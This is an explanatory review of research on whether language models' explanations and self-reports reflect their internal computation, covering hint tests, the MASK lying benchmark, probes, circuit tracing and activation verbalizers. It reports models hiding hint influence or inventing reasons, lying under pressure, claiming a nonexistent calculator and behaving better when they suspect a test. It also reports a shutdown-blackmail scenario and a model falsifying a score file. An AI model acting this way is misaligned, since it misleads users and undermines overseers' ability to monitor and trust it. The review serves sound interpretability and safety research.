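The search counted a trace if it contained a phrase like "the professor believes", whereas the judge had to decide whether the trace relied on the hint to reach its answer. If a trace mentions the professor and then argues from anatomy alone, the search counts it but the judge may not. The choice of standard changes the ranking of models. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B comes first by phrase search, at 98.9%, but seventh by the judge, at 68.3%. The panel was also limited to 4,000 characters of each trace, and traces often ran to thousands of tokens.

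Comparisons between studies are even less reliable. Young's judge gave DeepSeek-R1 an acknowledgement rate of 74.8%, almost double Anthropic's figure. Young suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, a broader standard of acknowledgement and possibly an update to the model. A model therefore has no single rate of disclosing its reasons, but every model in these studies sometimes followed a hint without acknowledging it.

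### What the trace contains and the answer leaves out

Most of these figures describe the reasoning trace, but many products hide or summarize it, so users may see only the answer text. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases from the same experiment in which the model gave the wrong answer suggested by the hint, and searched the reasoning trace and the answer text separately.

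| Hint keyword in the trace | Hint keyword in the answer text | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 32.4% |
| Yes | No | 55.4% |
| No | Yes | 0.5% |
| No | No | 11.8% |

Hint words appeared in about 88% of traces but only 33% of answers. When the trace contained one, the answer left it out 63% of the time. The share of cases with a hint word only in the trace ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for StepFun's Step-3.5-Flash. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B followed a hint 819 times, and none of those answers contained a hint word.

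Keyword matching misses paraphrases, as Young notes, but it can also produce false matches, because the lists contain ordinary words such as "source", "sequence", "evaluation" and "consistent" that can easily turn up in a trace for unrelated reasons. Traces are much longer than answers, so these false matches probably inflate the gap. About 6.5% of the outputs also hit a length limit, which may have cut off answers before they mentioned a hint.

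A bigger problem for interpreting the 55.4% is that many of the answers give no reasons. On a question about the lungs, Step-3.5-Flash concluded in its trace that the anatomy favored A, noted that the answer key listed C, and chose C. Its answer text was only the letter C. In the models with the largest gaps, most omissions were of this kind. The instructions were to select exactly one answer, so a bare letter was a natural reply. It hides how the model reached its answer but doesn't give the user a false explanation.

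Some answers give invented reasons. Young read more than 60 cases closely, including one about diabetic patients with urinary catheters. In its trace, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported option B. In its answer text, it justified the hinted option D by claiming that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, which leaves fewer minerals to encrust the catheter. That argument appeared nowhere in the trace. A user would have read a confident physiological argument with no sign that a hint had prompted it. Young does not report how common such cases are, so the 55.4% is best read as the frequency of omission, not of invented reasons.

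### Newer models and more ordinary causes

Tests that use misleading hints reveal less as models improve, because better models ignore the hints more often, and when they do, there is no influence to disclose. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "vanishing signal problem". It quotes Anthropic's statement, made at the 2025 release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, that the company had no viable dedicated test of faithful reasoning.

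In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) used the user's apparent preference as the cause, because even a strong model has reason to follow it. They tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. One scenario concerns a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model also receives signs of the user's politics. These signs come as a plain summary or as raw material, such as emails or browsing history, and appear either in the user's message or in a tool's output, such as the result of a mailbox search.

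Here the measure was whether a trace included an explicit decision to tailor the answer, because a trace can include a preference without the decision to follow it. In all 15 models, the decision appeared less often when the model had to infer the preference from raw material, and less often when the preference came from a tool than when it came from the user's message. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Instructing the models to name every source and explain how it shaped the answer did not reliably help. The instruction narrowed the message-tool gap in unstated tailoring for seven models and widened it for four. For some of the seven, the gap narrowed only because unstated tailoring rose for preferences in the user's message.

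One weakness of the test is that, on a two-sided issue, some answers will match the user's preference by chance, and a trace that doesn't mention the preference then leaves nothing out. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cases where the model had taken no firm position without the cue. Their test is closer to everyday use than one with a leaked answer key, since assistants now read people's mail and files. A user who asks such an assistant for a view on the vote may get one that fits the emails, with no mention of them even in the trace.

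Outsiders rely mostly on developers' own reports about the leading commercial models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) examined these reports through mid-October 2026. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's traces were substantially less useful for monitoring than those of earlier models, and its results suggested lower faithfulness in some scenarios. Anthropic's tests still found unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in more powerful models. Google DeepMind did not systematically report faithfulness tests in its safety reports. We can't use the developers' results to rank the models, because none of the three publishes a full set of tests and their methods differ, but the results suggest that unfaithful reasoning has not disappeared in better models.

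### Asking what would have changed the answer

Hint experiments test for omissions in a model's explanation. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) instead tested models' claims about what change to the input would have changed their answer. Suppose a model predicts that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 is at high risk of heart disease. A doctor asks what change would have led it to predict low risk, and the model answers that a pressure of 110 would have been enough. Anyone can check this by starting a new conversation and entering the same patient's details with a pressure of 110.

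The experimenters used prediction tasks with so few features that they could run each model on every possible input. One task had 1,920 combinations of age and education, and the model had to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. This showed exactly where the model's answer changed. A proposed alteration is valid if it really changes the model's prediction, and minimal if no smaller alteration would. The overshoot of a valid alteration is

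$$ED = d(z, z') - d(z, z^{*})$$

where $z$ is the original input, $z'$ the model's proposal, $z^{*}$ the nearest input that gets the other prediction, and $d$ a distance that runs from 0 to 1 across the dataset.

When asked only for a change, the seven models, all from 2024 and 2025, usually gave a valid one that was much larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 was valid every time, but on the heart disease task it overshot by an average of half the span of the data. When it had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house the dataset allowed in 46% of cases, which tells a buyer little beyond the fact that a very large house would cost more. When the experimenters asked for the smallest sufficient change, the models mostly changed too little, and average validity on the income task fell from 97% to 36%. Across all tasks, the models found a true minimum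 only 15% of the time.

Unstable predictions do not explain the failures. When the experimenters reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of the failed alterations failed under every wording. But locating an exact threshold is a demanding form of self-knowledge. A doctor who weighs blood pressure might also misjudge the value at which their verdict would change. Blood pressure may therefore still have played a part in the model's prediction, but a precise-sounding "110" from such a model needs checking, and it is one of the few self-reports that a user can check in a minute.

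### Ratings that follow a tool's description

Another way to test a self-report is to keep the situation fixed and change only the words around it. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) had four models try to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason. With each action, the model had to rate its strain from 1 ("at ease") to 7 ("maximum distress"). In some runs, it also had a tool that, according to its description, would clear accumulated strain and reset the model's processing state. The tool only returned a message that the reset was complete. In control runs, a neutral tool reported that the system was operational.

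After using the reset tool, models lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average, although no run succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5's ratings fell by 1.48 points after the reset and not at all after the neutral tool. GPT-5.1's fell by 0.38 after the reset and 0.08 after the neutral tool, a difference small enough to be chance. The comparison with the neutral tool is needed because a model may use a tool when its rating is at a peak, and the rating would then tend to fall anyway. Szeider then told the models to rate only their progress on the task and to treat words like "strain" as cosmetic. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 still lowered their ratings after a reset, while Opus 4.5 stopped using the tool.

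The ratings clearly did not track progress on the task, but they may have tracked something else. Szeider compares the reset to a sugar pill, which can reduce a patient's pain because the patient expects it to, making the report of less pain accurate. The description may likewise have changed a state inside the model that the rating reflected. Or the model may have written a lower number because that is how a story about a reset continues. The rating is grounded only in the first case, and we cannot tell from Szeider's data which case occurred.

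If a chatbot writes "I'm more confident now" after a step labeled "verification", the label alone may have produced that sentence, so users have reason to find out whether the step checked anything.

### Contradicting an answer given without pressure

None of these experiments asks whether a model states something that it represents as false. The MASK benchmark tries to. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as making a statement $S$ that differs from one's belief $B$, with the intent that someone accept $S$ as true. For each of 1,500 examples, they put the model in a situation where the truth was inconvenient, such as drafting a press statement. Separately, they asked about the same fact in neutral terms three times, with two further questions on related details for yes-or-no facts. If the neutral answers agreed, they took them as the model's belief. The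 comparison works like this:

| Fact: US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% | Neutral answer (belief) | Answer under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and honest | Above | Above | No lie |
| Correct belief, contradicted | Above | Not above | Lie |
| Wrong but honest | Not above | Not above | No lie |
| Evasive | Above | No clear statement | Not counted as a lie |

The models, from early 2025 or before, lied in 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63% (Grok 2) of examples. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but were, if anything, less honest. These scores are too old to use as estimates for today's models, but they still show that a test of factual knowledge cannot replace a test of honesty.

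MASK infers belief from consistent answers, without looking inside the network. A model that gives the same wrong answer whenever it is asked neutrally would count as believing that answer, even if its activations represented the truth. MASK also infers intent from how the situations are designed, rather than testing for it separately. The result is still easy to apply to ordinary use, where a company's instructions can put pressure on the model that the user never sees. The user gets only the pressured answer, but can recreate part of the experiment by asking the same factual question in a neutral setting.

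The benchmark also shows that a model's self-reports can be useful once it is no longer under pressure. After GPT-4o had answered under pressure, Ren and colleagues sent it a message meant to release it from its role and asked whether it had been honest. Its replies agreed with the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time. A model could do this by rereading its answer and comparing it with what it knows about the world, so it isn't necessarily introspection.

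### When an explanation helps predict the next answer

The strongest evidence that stated reasons are faithful comes from a test that Mayne and colleagues published in 2026. It is based on the idea that if an explanation reveals how a model decides, someone who reads it should be better at predicting the model's answers to similar questions. Suppose a model judges that a patient has heart disease and gives the patient's age as the main reason. If that explanation is faithful, it should help an observer predict the model's verdict on a younger patient who is otherwise the same.

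In the experiment the observers were five other language models. Each made one prediction after seeing only the model's first answer and another after also seeing the explanation. The measure, normalized simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$NSG = \frac{Acc_{\text{with}} - Acc_{\text{without}}}{1 - Acc_{\text{without}}}$$

For example, if the explanation raises the observers' accuracy from 70% to 80%, it removes a third of their errors, and the NSG is 0.33. A value of 0 means the explanation did not help, and a negative value means it misled them.

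Explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the observers' errors across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and reasoning traces also helped. The test used 7,000 pairs of questions on subjects such as disease, income and moral dilemmas, and the cases in each pair differed in at most two features. Explanations removed the smallest share of errors on moral dilemmas, 6% on average, and the largest on diabetes, 43%.

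However, any sensible account of why a patient seems ill could improve a prediction, even if it had nothing to do with how the model decided. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one that a model from another family had written for the same answer.

| Model family | Errors removed by the model's own explanation | Errors removed by another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
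| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations did better in every family, too consistently to dismiss as chance. But an outsider's explanation gave about nine tenths of the benefit, so most of the predictive value requires no access to the model's own states. Similarly, observers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments guessed the same reasons that the participants gave. Mayne and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage to privileged self-knowledge. That is plausible, but the advantage could also arise if the model's general tendencies shape both its decisions and its explanations. For example, a model that always gives great weight to age will tend to mention age even if it has no access to how it reached a particular verdict.

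In the same data, about 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men when it could have swerved into four women. Its explanation was that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the sexes, it swerved, which someone who read only the first explanation would have had no reason to expect.

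This result is compatible with the hint experiments because they test different causes. Age is part of the medical question, so any good explanation would discuss it. A planted answer key is an irrelevant or embarrassing cause, which a polished explanation tends to leave out. The same model can therefore score well on one test and badly on the other. NSG is also an average over many cases, so some explanations can be thoroughly misleading even when the score is positive. For a user, a stated reason is a fair guide to how the model treats similar cases, but weak evidence that nothing else influenced the answer.

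### What a missing hint can prove

Planted hints differ from most of the causes at work in an ordinary conversation. Experimenters choose them because they are easy to add, easy to recognize in a text and usually wrong. A habit from training or the phrasing of a question may shape an answer just as strongly, but a keyword search can't detect it. How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on what the hint suggests. In an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, cited by Young, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. An acknowledgement rate of 25% therefore doesn't mean that three quarters of a model's everyday explanations are unfaithful.

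Researchers also disagree about what an omission means. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that traces can mislead and should not be treated as sufficient explanations without further checks. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful, since a short text cannot list everything that influenced a large computation. In some of the models they studied, more than half of the traces that a hint test had flagged passed other tests of faithfulness. With a larger budget for generating text, mentions of the hint rose to as much as 90% in some settings.

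A hint can affect an answer through a reasoning trace that never mentions the hint. For example, a sentence about the answer key may lead a model to write arguments for C and then choose C because of them. Researchers can test whether an answer depends on the trace by altering the trace. Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this in 2023 by cutting traces short, inserting mistakes and rewording them. If the answer changes with the trace, the model was using what it had written. They found that how much models relied on the trace varied considerably from task to task.

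The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues still recommend reading traces for communication and monitoring, and Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all traces are faithful. Their disagreement matters most to someone who wants to rule out a hidden influence, because an incomplete explanation cannot do that, even if every reason in it affected the answer.

Leaving out a cause is also different from lying about it, which is why MASK counts only false statements. An answer that is just the letter C contains no claim about where the C came from, and even the invented argument about dilute urine may not reflect an intent to deceive. A few traces come closer to showing intent. In one, GPT-OSS-120B wrote a plan not to state in its answer that the hinted option was false, to "avoid confusion". This is evidence of a deliberate omission, but the model also wrote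 the trace, and the reason given there may not be why it left the statement out.

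## Measurements inside the network compared with what the model writes

Hint experiments can show that an explanation leaves out a cause, but they can't show what the network actually computed. Researchers who have a model's weights can study that computation directly by recording the activations while the model answers and comparing them with the text it writes.

### Reading activations and changing them

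The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model represents statements as true or false. They run it on thousands of statements that they have labeled, record the list of numbers $h$ at one layer, and adjust the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until

$$p(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

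comes out near 1 for the true statements and near 0 for the false ones. If the probe also works on new statements, the activations contain the information. The model may still make no use of it.

To test whether a model uses a pattern inside its network, researchers remove, strengthen or swap the pattern and check whether the output changes as they predicted. Kumaran and colleagues did this for the confidence a model states.

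### Answers settled before the reasoning ends

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes to find out when a reasoning model settles on its answer. They studied two models with public weights, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond contains 198 graduate-level science questions. At each point in a reasoning trace, a probe predicted the model's final answer from the activations so far. They also cut the trace off at that point and made the model answer immediately. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text so far and judged whether the reasoning model had committed to an answer.

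On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the trace, well before Gemini could identify the answer from the text. On the science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. The table shows the average difference in how fast accuracy rose. A value near 0 means the answer became readable in the text about as fast as it did inside the network.

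| Model and questions | Probe compared with text reader | Forced answer compared with text reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, recall | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, science | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, recall | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 0.227 | 0.185 |

One recall question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe's confidence in option B was above 90% before DeepSeek-R1 had written any reasoning. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence did not change. On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe's top answer was at first the one that was right for an older version of the language. It changed at about the point where the model noted the difference between versions in its reasoning.

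Boppana and colleagues call the first kind of reasoning "performative". The word suggests a show for an audience, which the data can't establish. A person who is fairly sure of an answer may still go through the other options as a check, and a probe that predicts the final answer doesn't prove that the model could no longer have changed it. But the text was misleading about how open the question was. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on recall questions, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout.

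Remarks such as "Wait, let me reconsider" were more informative. Together with sudden realizations and backtracking, they made up 2% of steps in those 215 traces and 4.5% in the others. According to the paper's abstract, such moments occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts, but these figures do not support so strong a claim. Seeing one at a given step raises the probability that the answer was not settled throughout from 59% to about 76%. The remarks also did not reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction.

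On the recall questions, answers were readable earlier in larger models. The smallest model in the DeepSeek family, with 1.5 billion parameters, started near chance and caught up only in the second half of its trace. If this pattern holds as models grow, more questions will become easy enough for a model to settle before it writes anything. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for the UK AI Security Institute that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor frontier models are weakening, some faster than expected.

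### How a model adds 36 and 59

A probe can show that an answer is present, but not how the network got it. To find out how, researchers trace circuits, the connected internal features that carry out a computation. A feature is a pattern of activity that stands for something recognizable, such as Texas or "the sum ends in 5". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They thought single neurons had too many different functions to interpret, so they trained a substitute network with 30 million features that reproduces much of what Claude's neurons do.

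For each prompt, the researchers start from the output token and calculate how much each feature contributed to the features after it. They drop the weak connections and group features with related meanings by hand. The resulting graph describes the substitute network, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, they change the same features in Claude itself. When a prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from Dallas through Texas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento".

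For 36 + 59, the graph had two main paths. One estimated the sum, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other handled only the last digits, using a feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, which led to "the sum ends in 5". Claude answered 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Claude replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This explanation is plausible, because schools teach this method and it gives the correct answer, but it is not faithful to the circuit. The network did combine the 6 and the 9, but the graph had no carried 1, and the first digit came from the rough estimate.

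Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations in its training data, and separately learned a way of adding that made its predictions correct.

The graph is incomplete, so it doesn't fully rule out a carrying step in a part the researchers did not capture. But the last-digit feature does affect Claude's output. It was also active when Claude predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the sum is 36 + 1959. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

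### Steps that match, and steps built backwards

The same study includes a case where the written steps match the computation. Asked for a calculation that involved the square root of 0.64, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote out its steps, and the graph showed it computing the square root of 64. The researchers also gave the model different answers that the user had supposedly found. Claude always arrived at 8 for the square root of 64, though it sometimes second-guessed itself first.

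The researchers then replaced the square root with the cosine of 23423, which the model can't work out directly. In one version, Claude wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, and the number appears to have been a guess. In another version, the user claimed to have got 4 by working the problem out by hand. Claude was going to multiply the cosine by 5 next, and the graph showed it dividing 4 by 5 and writing the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, Claude became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the user's number, the written steps led to the new number.

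A careful user could find that 0.8 is wrong with a pocket calculator, which gives about 0.755 in radians. Without the graph, though, the error would look like ordinary rounding, and the user would take the final 4 as confirmation of their own work when the model had only repeated their number. Unlike the hint experiments, the graph shows how the user's number reached the answer, but not why the model attended to it, because the method does not trace what directs attention.

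### What happens before "I don't know"

Circuit tracing also provides some of the better evidence that a model's self-report can be grounded in its internal computation. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku apologized and said it could find no definitive record of such a person. Lindsey and colleagues found a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default whenever a user asks the assistant a question. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features that suppress the first group. Batkin's name did not, so the first group stayed active and the model apologized.

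The researchers then artificially activated the "known answer" features while Claude read the question about Batkin. Claude named a sport, apparently at random, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features in the question about Jordan, Claude sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified". So the admission of ignorance depended on an internal state related to knowledge, as a grounded report should.

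That state mostly reflects whether a name is familiar, not whether the model can answer correctly. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to weaken the "can't answer" features, even though the model could not correctly name one of his papers. A user can therefore trust "I don't know" about an obscure person more than a confident answer about a well-known one. The interventions needed much stronger activity than occurs naturally, and some did not work as predicted, so these features are probably only part of the mechanism.

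Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose the published cases from those successes. The cases prove that such mechanisms exist in one model, but we can't use them to estimate what share of a chatbot's explanations are like the one about carrying the 1.

### Turning activations into sentences

Probes require researchers to know what they are looking for, and circuit graphs take skill and time to read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method whose output is ordinary text. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives the activation $h$ from one token position and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor,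 receives only the description and tries to recreate the activation. Training reduces the average error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2$$

where $AR(z)$ is the reconstruction. The verbalizer earns a higher reward when its description lets the reconstructor come closer. The trained pairs recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in activations.

This reward does not require a description to be true or even readable. The readable style comes from a first stage of training, in which both copies learned from summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. It wrote them in response to instructions to say what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of a passage. When a description sounds like an inner monologue, that tone may therefore come from the verbalizer's training, which makes the content better evidence than the phrasing.

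In one test, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, so a user would have assumed that 491 came from the tool. The descriptions indicated that Claude had already worked out 491 before it called the tool. A circuit graph of the same case supported this, showing that the earlier answer outweighed the tool's result. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where Claude gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

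### Suspecting a test without mentioning it

Developers test models in staged situations, and a model that recognizes the staging may behave better than it otherwise would. In one such test, Claude learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer, and in some runs it never mentioned a test in its reasoning. But a description of its activations read, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

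To measure how common this was, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if the description of any token referred to a test. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, such signs appeared in 16% of tests of destructive behavior while coding and in 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. In conversations with real users, the figure was below 1%.

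No one can compare these figures with what the model really believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the figures changed in the expected direction. When they rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven tests, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance. They also derived a pattern from prompts that tell the model it is being tested. Adding this pattern to the model's activations raised measured awareness in all six tests where they tried it, and subtracting the pattern lowered it.

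The second check is less convincing than it looks, because a good verbalizer should mention tests whenever researchers add a pattern for "this is a test", whether or not the pattern amounts to a belief. The realism check and the low figure for real conversations are better evidence, because in those cases the researchers changed only the text the model received. The absolute percentages mean little, since checking 100 tokens instead of 50 would have raised them.

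Another experiment tested whether the content of a description affects behavior. The hidden instructions rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for a random odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own. The model then gave odd numbers more often, which is a good sign that the descriptions had captured something it used. However, small changes to the prompt altered the behavior, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

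### Descriptions that make things up

The verbalizer is itself a language model, and some of its output is made up. For a passage on Korean history, it wrote that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle that does not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked its claims about the input and found that general themes were right more often than names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several neighboring tokens were also more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

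These checks cover only claims about the input text, which can be compared with the text itself. Claims about what the model suspects or intends, which matter most here, can't be checked this way. A verbalizer might also infer more than an activation contains. The researchers tested whether the two copies were using a private code by paraphrasing descriptions and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the copies were mostly relying on the ordinary meaning of the words.

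The researchers tested the method by auditing a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that colleagues had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its replies, and to conceal this. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because of a claim in its training documents that scoring systems prefer such recipes. An automated investigator run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover the motive behind this behavior. Without access to the training data, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% with other tools.

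That is a real improvement on a hard task, but the investigator still failed in at least 85% of runs. The result also depended on which layer the activations came from. Descriptions of activations from just before the middle of the network mentioned the motive, while those from two thirds of the way through mentioned only individual habits. When the investigator could search the pretraining documents, it quickly found the motive that way, and the descriptions didn't help further.

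### Which contents a model can put into words

The addition case raises the question of why a model can report some of its internal states and not others. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) propose an answer based on global workspace theory. According to this theory, most processing in the human brain happens unconsciously in specialized systems, and people can report only what enters a small shared workspace. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something with a similar function in Claude, mainly Sonnet 4.5, and took no position on whether Claude has experiences.

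They started from the idea that reportable contents are those that could influence what the model writes later. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how a small change in the activation $h_\ell$ at position $t$ would alter the final layer at that position and all later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

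Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model write at some point. Averaging over texts picks out what the model could generally put into words, rather than what it is about to write in one particular text.

When the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" was high on the list just before the answer. When they swapped the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, Claude named rugby. They also split the model's representation of a concept into the part that these word patterns can express and the rest. The expressible part made up only 6% to 7% of the variation, but swapping it alone put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the rest.

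In another experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The effect depended on the task.

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the country's currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
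| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether another language intrudes | Yes | Yes |

After the swap, the answer "French" came from an internal pattern, but the model kept writing Spanish using a different part of the network. A report can have a real internal cause and still misdescribe the process that produces the model's output. Claude also broke lines of text at the right width without any number appearing among the word patterns. When asked how long a line was, it answered 46, and that number did appear among the patterns. Replacing numbers in the forties with ones in the sixties then changed the answer to 65, but not where Claude broke its lines.

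The two paths in the addition case may be similarly automatic, which would explain why Claude described the school method. This is a guess, because Gurnee and colleagues studied different tasks in newer models and could not predict which tasks would use the workspace.

Their results also help explain when written reasoning matters. When they removed the strongest word patterns at every position, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy fell to near zero on problems with an intermediate step it had to work out without writing it down. Its performance on math problems fell much less when it could write out the steps, apparently because the text served as working memory, as Levy and colleagues argue.

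### Words for emotions and intentions

The word lists sometimes contain reactions that the model's text does not mention. In safety tests, Gurnee and colleagues found "panic" in the lists. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives further examples from Claude. When researchers told the model not to think about something and the forbidden concept appeared anyway, "damn" and "failure" often appeared with it. Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the file of scores instead, and "manipulation" appeared as it typed the false values.

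A word on such a list shows that an activation makes the model more likely to write that word, but not what the word refers to. "Panic" might describe the model's own state, a character in the scenario or the kind of scene. "Manipulation" is also a neutral term for altering data.

To learn more, researchers have to change the patterns. In the blackmail scenario, "fake" and "fictional" appeared on the list for Sonnet 4.5 before it had written anything, and the model never attempted blackmail. When researchers removed these patterns and related ones, it sometimes did. Suspecting a test therefore probably contributed to the model's good behavior. This agrees with the descriptions for Opus 4.6 and is stronger evidence because removing the patterns changed the behavior.

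Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar test on statements about experience. Asked to narrate its stream of consciousness, Claude normally uses rich, sensory language. When the researchers removed the strongest internal word patterns, Claude still wrote coherently but in a flat, mechanical style. Random changes of the same size had little effect. Claude's writing also became flat when it described how someone else would feel on opening a letter from a long-lost acquaintance. The vivid language therefore depends on identifiable internal contents, but Claude uses the same contents to imagine someone else's feelings. This gives little reason to read its descriptions of its own feelings as reports of a state it is in.

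The method covers only concepts that have a one-token name, does not show how the words on a list relate to each other, and produces some lists that make no sense to the researchers. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a harmful habit could become automatic and bypass the workspace, as line breaking does.

### Who takes the measurements

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's research on its own models, whose weights outsiders don't have. The company has an interest in showing that its tools work, and it chooses which cases to publish. But it is less likely to be selecting cases that make Claude look good, because some of the results are unflattering, such as falsified scores and good behavior that depends partly on Claude suspecting a test.

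Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the workspace paper and published their responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Two of the experts, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, helped develop the theory that inspired the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they write that the report changed during their exchanges with its researchers, partly in response to their questions. Such scrutiny can improve a study, but it does not replicate the experiments.

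Outsiders can at least try the methods on other models. Anthropic has released code for both the descriptions and the word lists, along with trained verbalizers for several open models. Boppana and colleagues, at the company Goodfire and at Harvard, studied models that other companies had built. In principle, people who run an open model could apply these tools to their own conversations. Describing every token of a 200-token reply would take about 100,000 tokens of text, at about 500 per description, and users would still have to work out which parts were made up.

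## Experiments that plant an internal state and ask the model to report it

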